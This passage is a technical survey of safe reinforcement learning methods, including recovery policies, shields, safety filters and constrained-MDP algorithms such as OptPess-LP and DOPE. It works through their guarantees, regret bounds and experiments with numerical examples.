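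Resampling works only if the policy proposes a safe action often enough. If one proposal in a thousand is safe, 100 draws contain a safe one less than 10 per cent of the time. A recovery policy can look for a safe action directly. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL outperformed a method that rejected and resampled actions using the same kind of critic. That method was not designed to overestimate danger, so the result may not hold for conservative critics.

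Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · A/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in F, Δ is the average overestimate, δ limits how far one update may change the policy, and A is the largest change in failure probability that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. Overestimating lowers the bound and large updates raise it. A is unknown before the update, so the condition that guarantees a failure probability below χ uses A's largest possible value, 2. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is then about 2,800. Δ would have to exceed 28 to compensate, which is impossible because the critic's estimates never exceed 1. The guarantee would apply only if each update changed the policy far less.

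They also show that if χ shrinks like 1/√t, total failures over T steps grow like √T, a sublinear bound in the sense of the earlier table.

The experiments, published in 2021, covered five simulated robot tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The conservative critic cut the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, while keeping rewards similar or better. A stricter χ reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ = 0 there were "quite a few failures", which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

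### What the reward learner learns from an override

Suppose a robot's task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns left instead. The agent can record the result under the executed action, turning left, or the proposed one, driving into the wall. If it records the executed action, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes driving into the wall and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action. When they recorded the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed the block task.

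In DESTA, all the policies learn from the executed action, so the reward learner learns the value of a safe manoeuvre and may come to choose it without intervention. A policy trained on relabelled data, in which its proposed action replaces the executed one, may learn that driving at a wall is harmless because the safety system always turns the robot away. Relabelling is less necessary with a table of Q-values, because a program can skip a forbidden action and look up the best permitted one. A policy network that outputs continuous steering or motor commands may have no list of actions to search.

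The table compares the three methods with the adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues and the perfect filter of Oh and colleagues.

| Method | Condition for refusing a proposal | Source of the replacement | Action recorded for the reward learner | Safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | Estimated risk above a limit | Recovery policy | Proposed | Recorded violations, then training data |
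| DESTA | Expected saving exceeds the cost of intervening | Safety learner's policy | Executed | Safety costs met in training |
| Conservative Safety Critics | Overestimated failure probability above a threshold | Another draw from the same policy | Executed | Failures met in training |
| Adaptive shield | Estimated chance of staying safe too low | Permitted action with the highest Q-value | Executed | Possible transitions, then counts |
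| Perfect filter | Action might leave the safe set | The filter | Proposed | The whole safe set |

### Shields that learn their model during training

The original shields, from 2018, require a model of every part of the environment that matters for safety. Before training starts, a program called a model checker uses this model to calculate how likely the agent is to stay safe after each action. The original shields permit no risk, but later probabilistic ones permit some. Collecting the data for such a model before training can be dangerous.

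Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their algorithm combines learning the model, building the shield and learning the policy in one loop:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts so far, which are all zero at first.
2. Calculate a shield from the estimate.
3. Run 1,000 episodes of Q-learning under this shield, adding every transition to the counts.
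4. Return to the first step.

By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95 per cent probability. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose probability is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

The estimates are intervals, and the designer has to decide which end the shield uses. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the pessimistic estimate of 30 per cent and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10 per cent and permits it. The method of Müller and colleagues is optimistic about danger in this way, which gives the agent data but may lead to violations.

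The width of the intervals depends on how much certainty the designer demands. Suppose the agent slips in 3 of 100 moves. If the designer wants 90 per cent confidence that the intervals for 1,000 transitions are all correct, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of about 22 percentage points either side. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 2,000 moves. By default, Brorholt and colleagues use a quicker method, which starts with a wide interval and gives it the weight of 5 to 10 observations. If that interval is 1 to 99 per cent, the same 100 moves narrow it to about 3 to 12 per cent. This method has no statistical guarantee for finite data, but the version with guaranteed intervals sometimes failed to obtain a precise enough model.

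They tested the method in five small environments, with 100 repetitions of each setting, and compared it with a shield calculated from the true probabilities. In most environments, the two shields led to about the same number of violations during training, which the researchers plot as running totals. The final policies were unsafe in the following proportions of episodes:

| Environment | Danger | Unsafe episodes |
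|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Another plane changing altitude at random | 8.3% |
| Antlion | A predator towards which the agent slips | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Holes on the way to several goals | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | A rewarding road with a small risk at each step | 0.0% |
| Gravity | A gravity well near the checkpoints | 3.9% |

The aircraft figure is above the shield's 5 per cent limit, and optimistic estimates did better in that environment. The robust shield treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous, so it can keep the agent on the first tolerable route even when an unexplored one is safer. Before the first update, the shield has almost no data and rates nearly every action as unsafe, so during the first 1,000 episodes it mostly permits the actions it rates as least unsafe.

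Updating the shield with new data improves it but also disturbs the reward learner, because the same proposal can have a different result after the update. In the gravity environment, updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the average reward from 12.92 to −2.32 and the share of unsafe episodes from 8.2 per cent to zero. In the aircraft environment, the more frequent updates raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0 to 12.9 per cent. Brorholt and colleagues found no interval that suited every environment.

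The shield's horizon had a more consistent effect in the gravity environment. Increasing it from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

### The theorem on permissive filters

Oh and colleagues argue that safety does not always reduce reward, contrary to what results like these suggest. They base this on their theorem about perfect filters, published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2026 conference. Their perfect filter replaces an action only if it might take the agent out of the safe set, the states from which the agent can be certain of avoiding failure forever. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop has left the safe set even before it crashes.

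Suppose training in the filtered environment produces a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible there. The theorem shows that the same policy, used with the same filter, also has a return within ε of the best safe policy's return in the original environment. The agent never leaves the safe set, even if the learning algorithm is poor.

The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect and never changes, that the safe set is not empty, and that every episode starts inside it. It also assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time and that the rewards are bounded. The designer can reuse the filter for any number of tasks as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure do not change. The theorem describes the return that training eventually reaches but does not bound how long this takes.

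The simulated car that had no violations with a safe-stop filter came from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. In the Goal task it drove to a target without hitting pillars or crossing a wall, and in the Circle task it drove fast around a circle inside a wall. Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard constrained method, had more violations than a learner using either the safe-stop filter or the neural approximation of a perfect filter. On the Circle task the filtered learner also converged faster and reached a higher return, probably because high speed earns reward there and often sends an unfiltered car into the wall. The filter sped up convergence less on the Goal task, where the shortest route was often clear of obstacles.

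These filters only approximate the one in the theorem, which Oh and colleagues call "idealized". The stopping filter approves an action only if its fallback policy can stop the car within a fixed number of steps afterwards. This keeps the car safe but may forbid actions that a better driver could recover from. Calculating the safe set exactly is impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car provides more than 40 observations. The experiments therefore show that an approximate filter can be good enough in two driving tasks, but the claim of optimality depends on the proof.

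### The price of not knowing the safe set

If the theorem is right, enforcing safety does not in itself reduce the reward that a learner can earn below that of the best safe policy. A learner falls short of that policy in the long run because its filter blocks some safe actions, which happens when the designer or the safety learner has only an inexact version of the safe set.

The gravity experiment of Brorholt and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much reward is lost to shielding and how much to learning the model. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.35 and was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes. With a shield based on the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5 per cent. With the adaptive shield, which had to learn the probabilities during training, it earned 8.27 and was about as safe. Nearly all the improvement in safety came with the first drop in reward,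 of 10.5. The further drop of 11.6 came from having to learn the model and brought almost no additional safety. These figures only approximately separate the two losses, since the three policies also differ in how well Q-learning happened to do.

The first drop is consistent with the theorem, which compares the learner only with other safe policies. An agent can still earn more reward by behaving dangerously, so even one with perfect knowledge may have to give up some reward to stay safe.

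Reward and safety are also harder to separate if the designer tolerates some risk. Suppose the limit for an episode is 5 per cent and the agent comes to two shortcuts, each with a 4 per cent risk. It may take one but not both. A filter that always blocks the second shortcut loses reward if the second is more valuable, and a filter that blocks both always loses reward. The right choice depends on the rewards, so a filter based only on the dangers can't always make it. With zero tolerance this problem doesn't arise, because taking one safe action never rules out another.

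The count of zero violations also excludes any failures that occurred while Oh and colleagues were learning the safe set in a simulator. Without an accurate simulator, someone has to supply the safe set or the agent has to learn it from experience, and this brings back the uncertainty that makes Recovery RL and the adaptive shield imperfect.

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, learn the safe set and the task together for groups of cooperating agents. Each agent has one policy for the task and another for finding the states that the group can keep safe. If h(x) is negative when state x breaks a safety rule, the value of x under the safety policies is

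V(x) = γ_h · min{ h(x), V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value is negative if the group will break the rule at any later time, so the states with non-negative values form a set that these policies can keep safe. Inside that set the task policies pursue reward, and outside it they try to limit the violations.

The agents update their policies one at a time and converge to a point where no single agent can improve the result by changing its own policy. Several agents changing their policies together might still find a larger safe set and a higher reward. The proof covers deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions. In tests with neural networks, the method had fewer violations and earned higher rewards than earlier multi-agent methods.

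## Keeping every episode within a cost limit when a safe policy is known

Most of the safety learners described so far evaluate one proposed action at a time. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent commits to a policy before each episode, and the limit applies to that policy's expected cost, so the agent can evaluate whole policies instead. The reward and safety learners become two sets of estimates in a single planning problem, optimistic for rewards and pessimistic for costs, as in the method of Kitamura and colleagues.

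Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that such an agent can, with high probability, keep every episode within the limit while its regret grows only on the order of √K. The earlier OptCMDP algorithm, which Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta published in 2020, also has regret of order √K, but its total violation can grow at the same rate. An algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff from the same year avoids violations, but its regret bound grows as the 3/4 power of time, and the agent must know the transition probabilities in advance.

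Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with no information about the transitions, rewards or costs, but it needs a baseline policy whose expected cost b is below the limit d. The safety gap is G = d − b.

### The planning problem in OptPess-LP

Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let the reward and the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. The agent keeps separate counts for each step h of the episode, so N is the number of times it has taken action a in state s at that step. V(π; c, P) stands for the expected total of c over an episode under policy π and transition probabilities P. Before each episode, the agent goes through five steps:

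1. It estimates every transition probability by the observed frequency, and every reward and cost by the observed average. The estimates are P̂, r̂ and ĉ.
2. It calculates a confidence radius β = √(Z/N), where Z = log(16 S²AHK/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate stays within its radius of the truth in all K episodes.
3. It adds a bonus to the reward, r⁺ = r̂ + αβ, where α = 1 + SH + 4H(1 + SH)/G.
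4. It inflates the cost, c⁺ = ĉ + (1 + SH)β.
5. It calculates the baseline policy's inflated cost, V(π; c⁺, P̂). If this is at least (d + b)/2, halfway between the baseline's true cost and the limit, the agent runs the baseline policy. Otherwise it finds and runs the policy that solves

maximise V(π; r⁺, P̂) subject to V(π; c⁺, P̂) ≤ d.

Liu and colleagues find the policy by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Ordinary dynamic programming can't solve this problem because it works out the best action in each state separately, whereas under the limit, cost incurred in one state leaves less room for cost in the others. The unknowns in the linear program are the probabilities w_h(s, a) that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. The reward and the cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, Σ w·r⁺ and Σ w·c⁺. Further constraints make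 the probability of being in a state equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step. The agent recovers the policy by dividing w_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s. This policy often has to choose at random between actions, because a CMDP may have no optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

The bonus and the inflation come from the same radius, so an untried action has both a very high estimated reward and a very high estimated cost. In a problem with 21 states, two actions, ten steps, a limit of 5 and a baseline cost of 1, with K at a billion and δ at 0.05, an untried action has an inflated cost of about 1,260. If the baseline's inflated cost has fallen to 3, the agent has 2 units to spare and can plan to take the untried action in at most about one episode in 630. After 100 tries, the inflation is a tenth as large, and the agent can take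 the action ten times as often. An RCRL agent avoids an action completely while the action's estimated risk is over the limit and another action qualifies. OptPess-LP instead limits the expected cost of a whole policy, so its agent can test a doubtful action rarely enough to stay within the limit.

### Why no episode exceeds the limit

The proof shows that a policy's inflated cost is at least its true cost. The agent could underestimate a policy's cost in two ways. Its estimate of a step's cost could be too low, by at most β. Its transition probabilities could also be wrong, so that it expects to reach states with lower future costs than it will. Each of the S probabilities is off by at most β, and no state leads to more than H in future costs, so this second error is at most SHβ per step. The inflation (1 + SH)β covers both errors.

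To turn this into a statement about whole episodes, Liu and colleagues use a standard identity for the difference between two models:

V(π; c⁺, P̂) − V(π; c, P) = E Σ_h [ (c⁺ − c) + Σ over s′ of (P̂ − P)(s′) · W(s′) ].

Here W(s′) is the true expected cost from s′ to the end of the episode, and the expectation runs over episodes that follow the estimated probabilities P̂. At every step the first term in the brackets is at least SHβ and the second is at least −SHβ, so the whole sum cannot be negative. Therefore

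true cost ≤ inflated cost ≤ d

for any policy that the planning problem allows. In the remaining episodes the agent runs the baseline policy, which is safe by assumption.

The inequality holds for all policies at once. This matters because the agent searches through a huge number of policies and picks the one that looks best, which is often one whose cost it has underestimated by chance. A guarantee that covered only a policy fixed in advance might not hold for the one the agent picks.

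Safety doesn't depend on knowing the exact value of b, because the agent uses b only to decide when to stop running the baseline policy and how large to make the reward bonus. Liu and colleagues show that an upper bound on b is enough. A strict δ requires little extra data, since δ enters only through a logarithm. In the problem with 21 states, making failure of the guarantee a thousand times less likely raises the data needed for a given radius by about 19 per cent.

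### Mixing the best policy with the baseline

Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline policy costs 6 and the best safe policy costs 10. If the agent is uncertain about each cost by 1 unit, it has to treat them as 7 and 11. It can't run the best policy, but it can run a mixture that follows the best policy with probability w and the baseline otherwise. The mixture meets the limit if

11w + 7(1 − w) ≤ 10,

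which gives w = 3/4. If the best policy earns 20 and the baseline earns 8, the mixture earns 17, so caution costs 3 per episode. The mixture's true expected cost is only 9.

If the baseline instead costs 9, the same uncertainty of 1 raises its inflated cost to the limit of 10, so the agent can't give the best policy any weight. To give it a weight of 3/4 again, the agent must reduce its uncertainty to 0.25, since 10.25 × 3/4 + 9.25 × 1/4 = 10. Uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n, so this takes about sixteen times as much data.

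When both policies have the same uncertainty u, the largest weight is w = 1 − u/G, so the agent loses a fraction u/G of the difference in reward. The 1/G in the regret bounds comes from this fraction, where G is the safety gap.

If an agent chose between two policies by tossing a coin, some single policy that randomises separately in each state would visit every state and action as often, on average, as that mixture. The linear program considers all such single policies and may find one better than the mixture, so the agent never has to identify the best policy or toss a coin.

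### Why regret grows like the square root of K

Liu and colleagues add up three sources of regret. One is the episodes in which the agent runs the baseline policy. Each adds at most H to the regret, and the number of such episodes is at most of order H⁴S³A / min(G, G²) however large K becomes, so this part of the regret stops growing.

The proof then compares the best policy's true reward with the optimistic reward of the policy the agent chose. Because the mixture is a permitted policy, the agent's choice must have at least as high an optimistic reward as the mixture. The mixture gives up some true reward, but the bonus α is large enough to offset that loss in the optimistic reward. The chosen policy's optimistic reward is therefore at least the best policy's true reward in every episode, so this comparison adds no regret.

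What remains is the difference between the optimistic reward of the chosen policy and the reward it really brings. This depends on the bonuses for the states and actions the agent visits. On the nth visit the radius is proportional to 1/√n, and

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n.

After 10,000 visits the sum is about 200, not 10,000. The total is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly over all SA pairs at each of the H steps, which gives about 2H√(SAK). Multiplying by α, which is roughly 4SH²/G, gives a regret of order

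H³ √(S³AK) / G.

The agent may never learn the transition probabilities of actions it avoids, but the proof requires accurate estimates only along the policies the agent runs.

In the mixing example, suppose that after k episodes the agent's uncertainty about both costs is 100/√k, whichever policy it has been running. With the baseline that costs 6, the agent has to run the baseline for the first 625 episodes and loses 12 in each. After that it loses 300/√k per episode. Over a million episodes the total loss is about 590,000, or 0.59 per episode. Over four million the total only doubles. If the baseline costs 9 and still earns 8, the agent has to run it for 10,000 episodes, and the total loss over a million episodes is about 2.3 million. A safety gap one quarter the size makes the initial phase sixteen times as long and the later losses four times as large.

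### Choosing the transition model as well

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, tried to make this approach practical. DOPE stands for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". Like OptPess-LP, it adds a bonus to the reward and a margin to the cost. The second dose of optimism is that the agent doesn't plan with the estimated transition probabilities. It considers every set of probabilities P′ within the confidence set 𝒫 and chooses the policy and the probabilities together:

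maximise V(π; r⁺, P′) over π and over P′ in 𝒫, subject to V(π; c⁺, P′) ≤ d.

Bura and colleagues minimise an objective cost, which is equivalent to maximising reward. A linear program can still solve the problem if its unknowns are the probabilities z_h(s, a, s′) of being in state s at step h, taking action a and arriving in state s′. The share of each action's probability that goes to s′ must then lie within the radius around P̂(s′ | s, a), which is a linear constraint. With 21 states, two actions and ten steps, these unknowns number 8,820 instead of 420, and the agent solves a new program before each episode.

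DOPE also uses narrower radii for the transition probabilities:

β(s, a, s′) = √(4 p̂(1 − p̂)L/N) + 14L/(3N),

where p̂ is the estimated probability and L is a logarithmic factor. An outcome that almost always or almost never happens has a small variance, and this formula takes advantage of that. OptPess-LP gives each of the S next states a radius of order 1/√N, which adds up to S/√N. In DOPE the main terms add up to at most about √(S/N), because the probabilities themselves sum to 1. With 21 states, that replaces a factor of 21 with one of about 4.6. If an action always leads to the same state, the main term vanishes and the radius shrinks like 1/N.

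DOPE runs the baseline policy for a fixed number of episodes, K₀, and then switches to the program. K₀ is of order S²AH⁴/G², which is enough episodes for the baseline policy to satisfy the program's constraint. OptPess-LP instead tests a condition before every episode. If the designer understates the baseline's cost, DOPE may switch before the program has a solution.

Optimism about transitions makes safety harder to prove, because the agent may choose transition probabilities that make its policy's cost look low. The margin in the cost must cover the largest difference between the chosen probabilities and the true ones. Bura and colleagues allow one radius for this difference, which is too little. If the estimate is 0.10 and the radius is 0.02, the true probability could be 0.12 while the agent plans with 0.08, a difference of 0.04. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning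 via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses two radii. Doubling the margin repairs this step and changes the regret bound only by a constant factor.

Yu and colleagues also found a smaller problem. The proof assumes that the margins never grow, so that once the baseline policy meets the constraint, it continues to meet it. But DOPE's radius can grow when an unexpected transition occurs. With L = 20, a transition that has never occurred in 1,000 tries has a radius of 0.093, which rises to 0.102 if the transition occurs on the next try. To fix this, they replace the sum of the radii with a slightly larger expression that depends only on the number of visits.

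### Tighter margins and the regret bounds

Yu and colleagues' DOPE+ has the same structure as DOPE but needs less pessimism for long episodes. Liu and Bura and their colleagues calculate their margins by assuming that a wrong transition can change the future cost by as much as H at every step. That can't happen throughout an episode. If the transition at one step determines whether the agent will incur nearly all of the possible cost or none of it, later transitions can have little effect on the cost.

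Yu and colleagues make this precise with the law of total variance, under which the uncertainty resolved at each step adds up to the variance of the total cost. The total cost lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². They prove a limit of 2H² for the sum, whereas treating each step separately gives H³. For a 30-step episode, these limits are 1,800 and 27,000. The main coefficient in the margin therefore changes from 2H to 8√H, which is smaller only if H is above 16. The new margin also contains terms that shrink with more data.

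The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. OPSRL is the first version of DOPE, from 2021. The last column shows each bound divided by the lower bound for S = 20, H = 10 and G = 5.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Episodes over the limit | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H² S √(AK) | Permitted | 14 |
| OptPess-LP | H³ S^1.5 √(AK) / G | None | 126 |
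| OPSRL | H^3.5 S² √(AK) / G | None | 1,789 |
| DOPE | H³ S √(AK) / G | None | 28 |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S √(AK) / G | None | 9 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H^1.5 √(SAK) | – | 1 |

"None" means none with high probability. The lower bound comes from work on unconstrained problems, and it applies here because a CMDP in which every cost is zero is an ordinary decision problem. For the same reason, it does not show whether regret has to grow as the safety gap shrinks. When G is a fixed fraction of H, DOPE+ has the best possible dependence on episode length, but its regret bound is still a factor of √S above the lower bound.

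The terms omitted from the table can be much larger than those in it. For DOPE+, the omitted terms are of order H⁵S³A/G². With four actions and the other numbers as before, the √K term exceeds them only after about 2.6 billion episodes. The formulas therefore describe how regret grows in the very long run, and a designer can't use them to predict regret for a training run of ordinary length.

All of these bounds also grow with the number of states, so, unlike the 2025 result of Kitamura and colleagues, they are useless for problems with continuous or very large state spaces.

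### DOPE's experiments

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and OptCMDP in three small simulated problems, averaging over 20 runs:

- In the first, three states form a circle, and at each of six steps the agent either moves on or stays. Staying costs 1, with a limit of 3 per episode.
- In the second, a wireless base station sends video to a device that can store up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps the agent chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers with probability 0.1. It tries to keep the store from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average.
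- In the third, a shop with room for six items decides each day for a week how many to order. It tries to maximise revenue while limiting the costs of ordering and storage.

They also tested AlwaysSafe, a 2021 method with no regret bound, in the three-state problem. It had no violations, but its regret was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes when the runs ended.

DOPE's policies stayed within the cost limit in every episode of all three problems. Its regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline policy, then bent towards a square-root curve. OptCMDP had less regret but repeatedly exceeded the limit. OptPess-LP was safe but ran its baseline policy for so long that it had much more regret than DOPE.

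This is because OptPess-LP's margins shrink slowly. In the three-state problem, with a baseline cost of 0.6, a million planned episodes and δ = 0.05, it needs at least 220,000 episodes before the baseline's inflated cost falls to the halfway point. In the video problem, with a baseline cost of 1 and a billion planned episodes, it needs at least 40 million. DOPE's formula for K₀ gives about 550,000 episodes for the video problem, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem of Liu and colleagues is correct in both cases, but its √K behaviour begins only after a training run that few designers could carry out.

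In the first problem, Bura and colleagues describe the payoff for staying as a cost to minimise. If it were a cost, an agent that always moved on would have no cost of either kind, and the limit would never matter. They probably treated it as a reward, as in the third problem.

Bura and colleagues obtained each baseline policy by solving the problem under a stricter limit, but the paper is also inconsistent about how strict that limit was. The main text gives one fifth of the real limit, while the appendix gives one tenth for some problems. Either way, the safety gap was at least 80 per cent of the real limit, and the algorithm can leave the baseline soonest when the gap is large.

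Bura and colleagues varied the baseline and found that less conservative ones led to somewhat lower regret. This seems to contradict the regret bound, which grows as the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit shrinks. The mixing example suggests why this might happen. A baseline with a cost of 9 would normally earn more reward than one with a cost of 6. If reward rises in a straight line from 8 at a cost of 6 to 20 at a cost of 10, the baseline with a cost of 9 earns 17. With an uncertainty of 1, the agent can do no better than run this baseline all the time, but it still earns as much as it did by mixing with the lower-cost baseline. The loss depends on the difference in reward divided by the gap. The proof replaces the difference in reward with its largest possible value, H, which makes a small gap look worse than it often is. A small gap does the most harm when the baseline is also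 poor at the task.

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified version of the three-state problem, with 30-step episodes. Over 200,000 episodes and five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm exceeded the limit. However, the margin in their theorem includes a term of at least 10,000 H²S²/N. With 30 steps and three states, this term is still above 400 per step after 200,000 visits, although no episode can cost more than 30. An agent using that margin would have run the baseline policy throughout, so the experiment presumably used smaller constants than the proof requires. The results show that the design can work well in a small problem, but the theorem doesn't cover the version tested.

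### What a safe policy may still do

Because the theorems limit expected cost, a single episode can still exceed the limit. With a limit of 10, an agent could choose at random before each episode between a policy with an expected cost of 18, with probability one third, and a baseline that costs 6. The expected cost is then 10, so every episode counts as safe. In the video problem, the agent could use the fast service at all ten steps in a random half of the episodes and never in the rest. Since costs can't be negative, an expected cost of 10 means that at most a tenth of episodes can cost 100 or more.

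The experiments would not reveal such episodes, because Bura and colleagues measured violation by expected cost. They warn that their approach gives no guarantee for individual runs and that the system could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states. That could be enough to trip the circuit breakers in a power grid.

For a constraint on average energy use or passenger comfort, this is usually acceptable. A designer who wants to prevent rare disasters can set the cost to 1 for an episode that ends in disaster and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of disaster, and the theorems keep it below d in every episode. But the safety gap can never be larger than d. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, the baseline policy fails in 0.5 per cent of episodes, and the problem has 20 states, four actions and ten steps. DOPE's formula for K₀, again without constants and logarithms,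 gives 640 billion episodes of running the baseline policy. If the margins used the fact that an episode's cost never exceeds 1, this would fall to about 6 billion episodes, and the baseline would fail in about 30 million of them. If the limit is zero, no policy can have an expected cost strictly below it, so there is no safety gap and neither algorithm applies.

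## Learning when no safe policy is known

OptPess-LP and DOPE both need someone to supply a baseline policy before learning starts. As the two-action puzzle showed, an agent without such knowledge cannot rule out violations, so theorists try to limit its total violation. Most methods for this case use a different pair of learners. One improves the policy for reward minus a weight times the cost, and the other adjusts the weight.

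### The policy learner and the price learner

The price λ, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, combines reward and cost in a single quantity:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ [ V_c(π) − d ].

The policy learner tries to make L as large as possible, and the price learner tries to make it as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive and a higher price reduces L. In the standard version, which Müller and colleagues use for comparison, each learner takes one step per episode:

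πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) · exp( η · Qₖ(s, a) );

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η [ V_c(πₖ) − d ], kept between 0 and a maximum λ_max.

Qₖ(s, a) is the expected total of r − λₖc from taking action a in state s and then following πₖ. The step size η sets how fast both learners change. Neither update requires solving a linear program, and the policy can be a neural network, so designers often prefer these primal-dual methods for large problems.

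Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions. The fast action has a reward of 10 and a safety cost of 8, and the slow action has a reward of 4 and a safety cost of 2. If the expected cost can be at most 4, the best safe policy takes the fast action a third of the time and has an expected reward of 6. The agent starts with equal chances for both actions, a Lagrange multiplier of 0 and η = 0.2.

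| Round | Price | Chance of fast action | Expected cost | Excess | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 77% | 6.6 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 90% | 7.4 | 3.4 | 1.40 |

At a penalty weight of 1, the two actions are equally attractive, since 10 − 8 = 4 − 2. The weight exceeds 1 only after the third round, and until then every update makes the fast action more likely. The agent needs several more rounds to reverse this. It exceeds the limit in each of the first six rounds, stays below it for the next 17, and exceeds it again in round 24.

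Even a Lagrange multiplier of exactly 1 would not guarantee safety, because every mixture of the two actions would then be equally good for the policy learner, including always taking the fast action. A high starting multiplier only postpones the problem. With a starting value of 4, the agent in the example exceeds the limit in round 1, before its policy has changed, and then stays below it until round 29. By then the slack has reduced the multiplier to zero. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated the primal-dual method with starting multipliers of 0 and 4, and the method violated the constraint significantly in both cases. Constrained Policy Optimization and the paper's own method stayed safe during training.

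### A safety margin in the price update

The multiplier λ also records past violations. Each round changes it by η times the excess, unless that would take it below 0 or above λ_max. If λ starts at zero and never reaches λ_max, the sum of the excesses, with slack counted as negative, is therefore at most the current λ divided by η. In the first six rounds of the example, the agent exceeds the limit by 15.8 in total, and λ rises to 0.2 × 15.8 = 3.16. By the end of round 15, slack has cancelled all of this excess.

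Liu and colleagues add a safety margin to this record in their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual. The agent has to know the expected cost b of some strictly safe policy, and therefore the safety gap G = d − b, but it doesn't have to know the policy. In episode k it goes through three steps:

1. It makes optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, r̃ = r̂ + (1 + SH)β and c̃ = ĉ − (1 + SH)β, where β is the confidence radius from OptPess-LP.
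2. It runs the policy that maximises V(π; r̃, P̂) − [λₖ / (GH√k)] · V(π; c̃, P̂), which it can find by dynamic programming.
3. It updates the record to λₖ₊₁ = max{ 0, λₖ + V(πₖ; c̃, P̂) + εₖ − d }, where it replaces a negative cost estimate with zero.

The weight on cost is now the record divided by GH√k. All the pessimism is in the margin εₖ, which shrinks roughly like √(log k / k). With a limit of 10, a margin of 1 and an estimated cost of 9.5, the record rises by 0.5 even though the estimate is within the limit. The policy learner assigns a low cost to an untried action and so tends to choose it, whereas OptPess-LP assigns the same action a very high cost.

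The proof splits the total violation into three parts:

total violation ≤ (true costs − optimistic estimates) + λ_{K+1} − Σ εₖ.

The first part is at most about 8H²√(S³AK·log(K/δ′)), where δ′ is δ divided by 16S²AH. The record λ_{K+1} grows only like H²√K. Liu and colleagues chose margins that add up to about 10H²√(S³AK·log(K/δ′)). Because 10 is more than 8, the margins eventually exceed the sum of the other two parts, and the bound on total violation stops growing. The regret is still of order √K.

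This total is a signed sum, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. The "bounded total violation" in the earlier table of guarantees adds up only the excesses, so it is a stronger guarantee than this one.

The constant can also be enormous. While εₖ is larger than the safety gap, there may be no policy that meets the tightened limit, so the proof allows violations until εₖ has fallen to half the gap. In the video problem from the DOPE experiments, where the limit is 5 and the safe policy has a cost of 1, that takes about 48 billion episodes. OptPess-PrimalDual avoids solving the linear programs that OptPess-LP requires, but its guarantee is no more practical.

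### When safe episodes no longer offset unsafe ones

A bound on the sum of excesses has to show that the policies themselves settle down, because a good average is no longer enough. Müller and colleagues achieve this by adding a damping term to L:

τ [ entropy of π + λ²/2 ].

The policy learner now receives a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, and the learner that sets the penalty weight multiplies the old weight by 1 − ητ before adding the excess. With both changes, the two learners have a single equilibrium.

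In the example with the fast and slow actions, when τ = 0.1 the Lagrange multiplier settles at 1.01, and the agent takes the fast action 35 per cent of the time. The expected cost is then 4.10, slightly over the limit of 4. The multiplier decays a little in every round, so it stays at that level only while the agent keeps exceeding the limit. A smaller τ brings the expected cost closer to the limit but weakens the damping.

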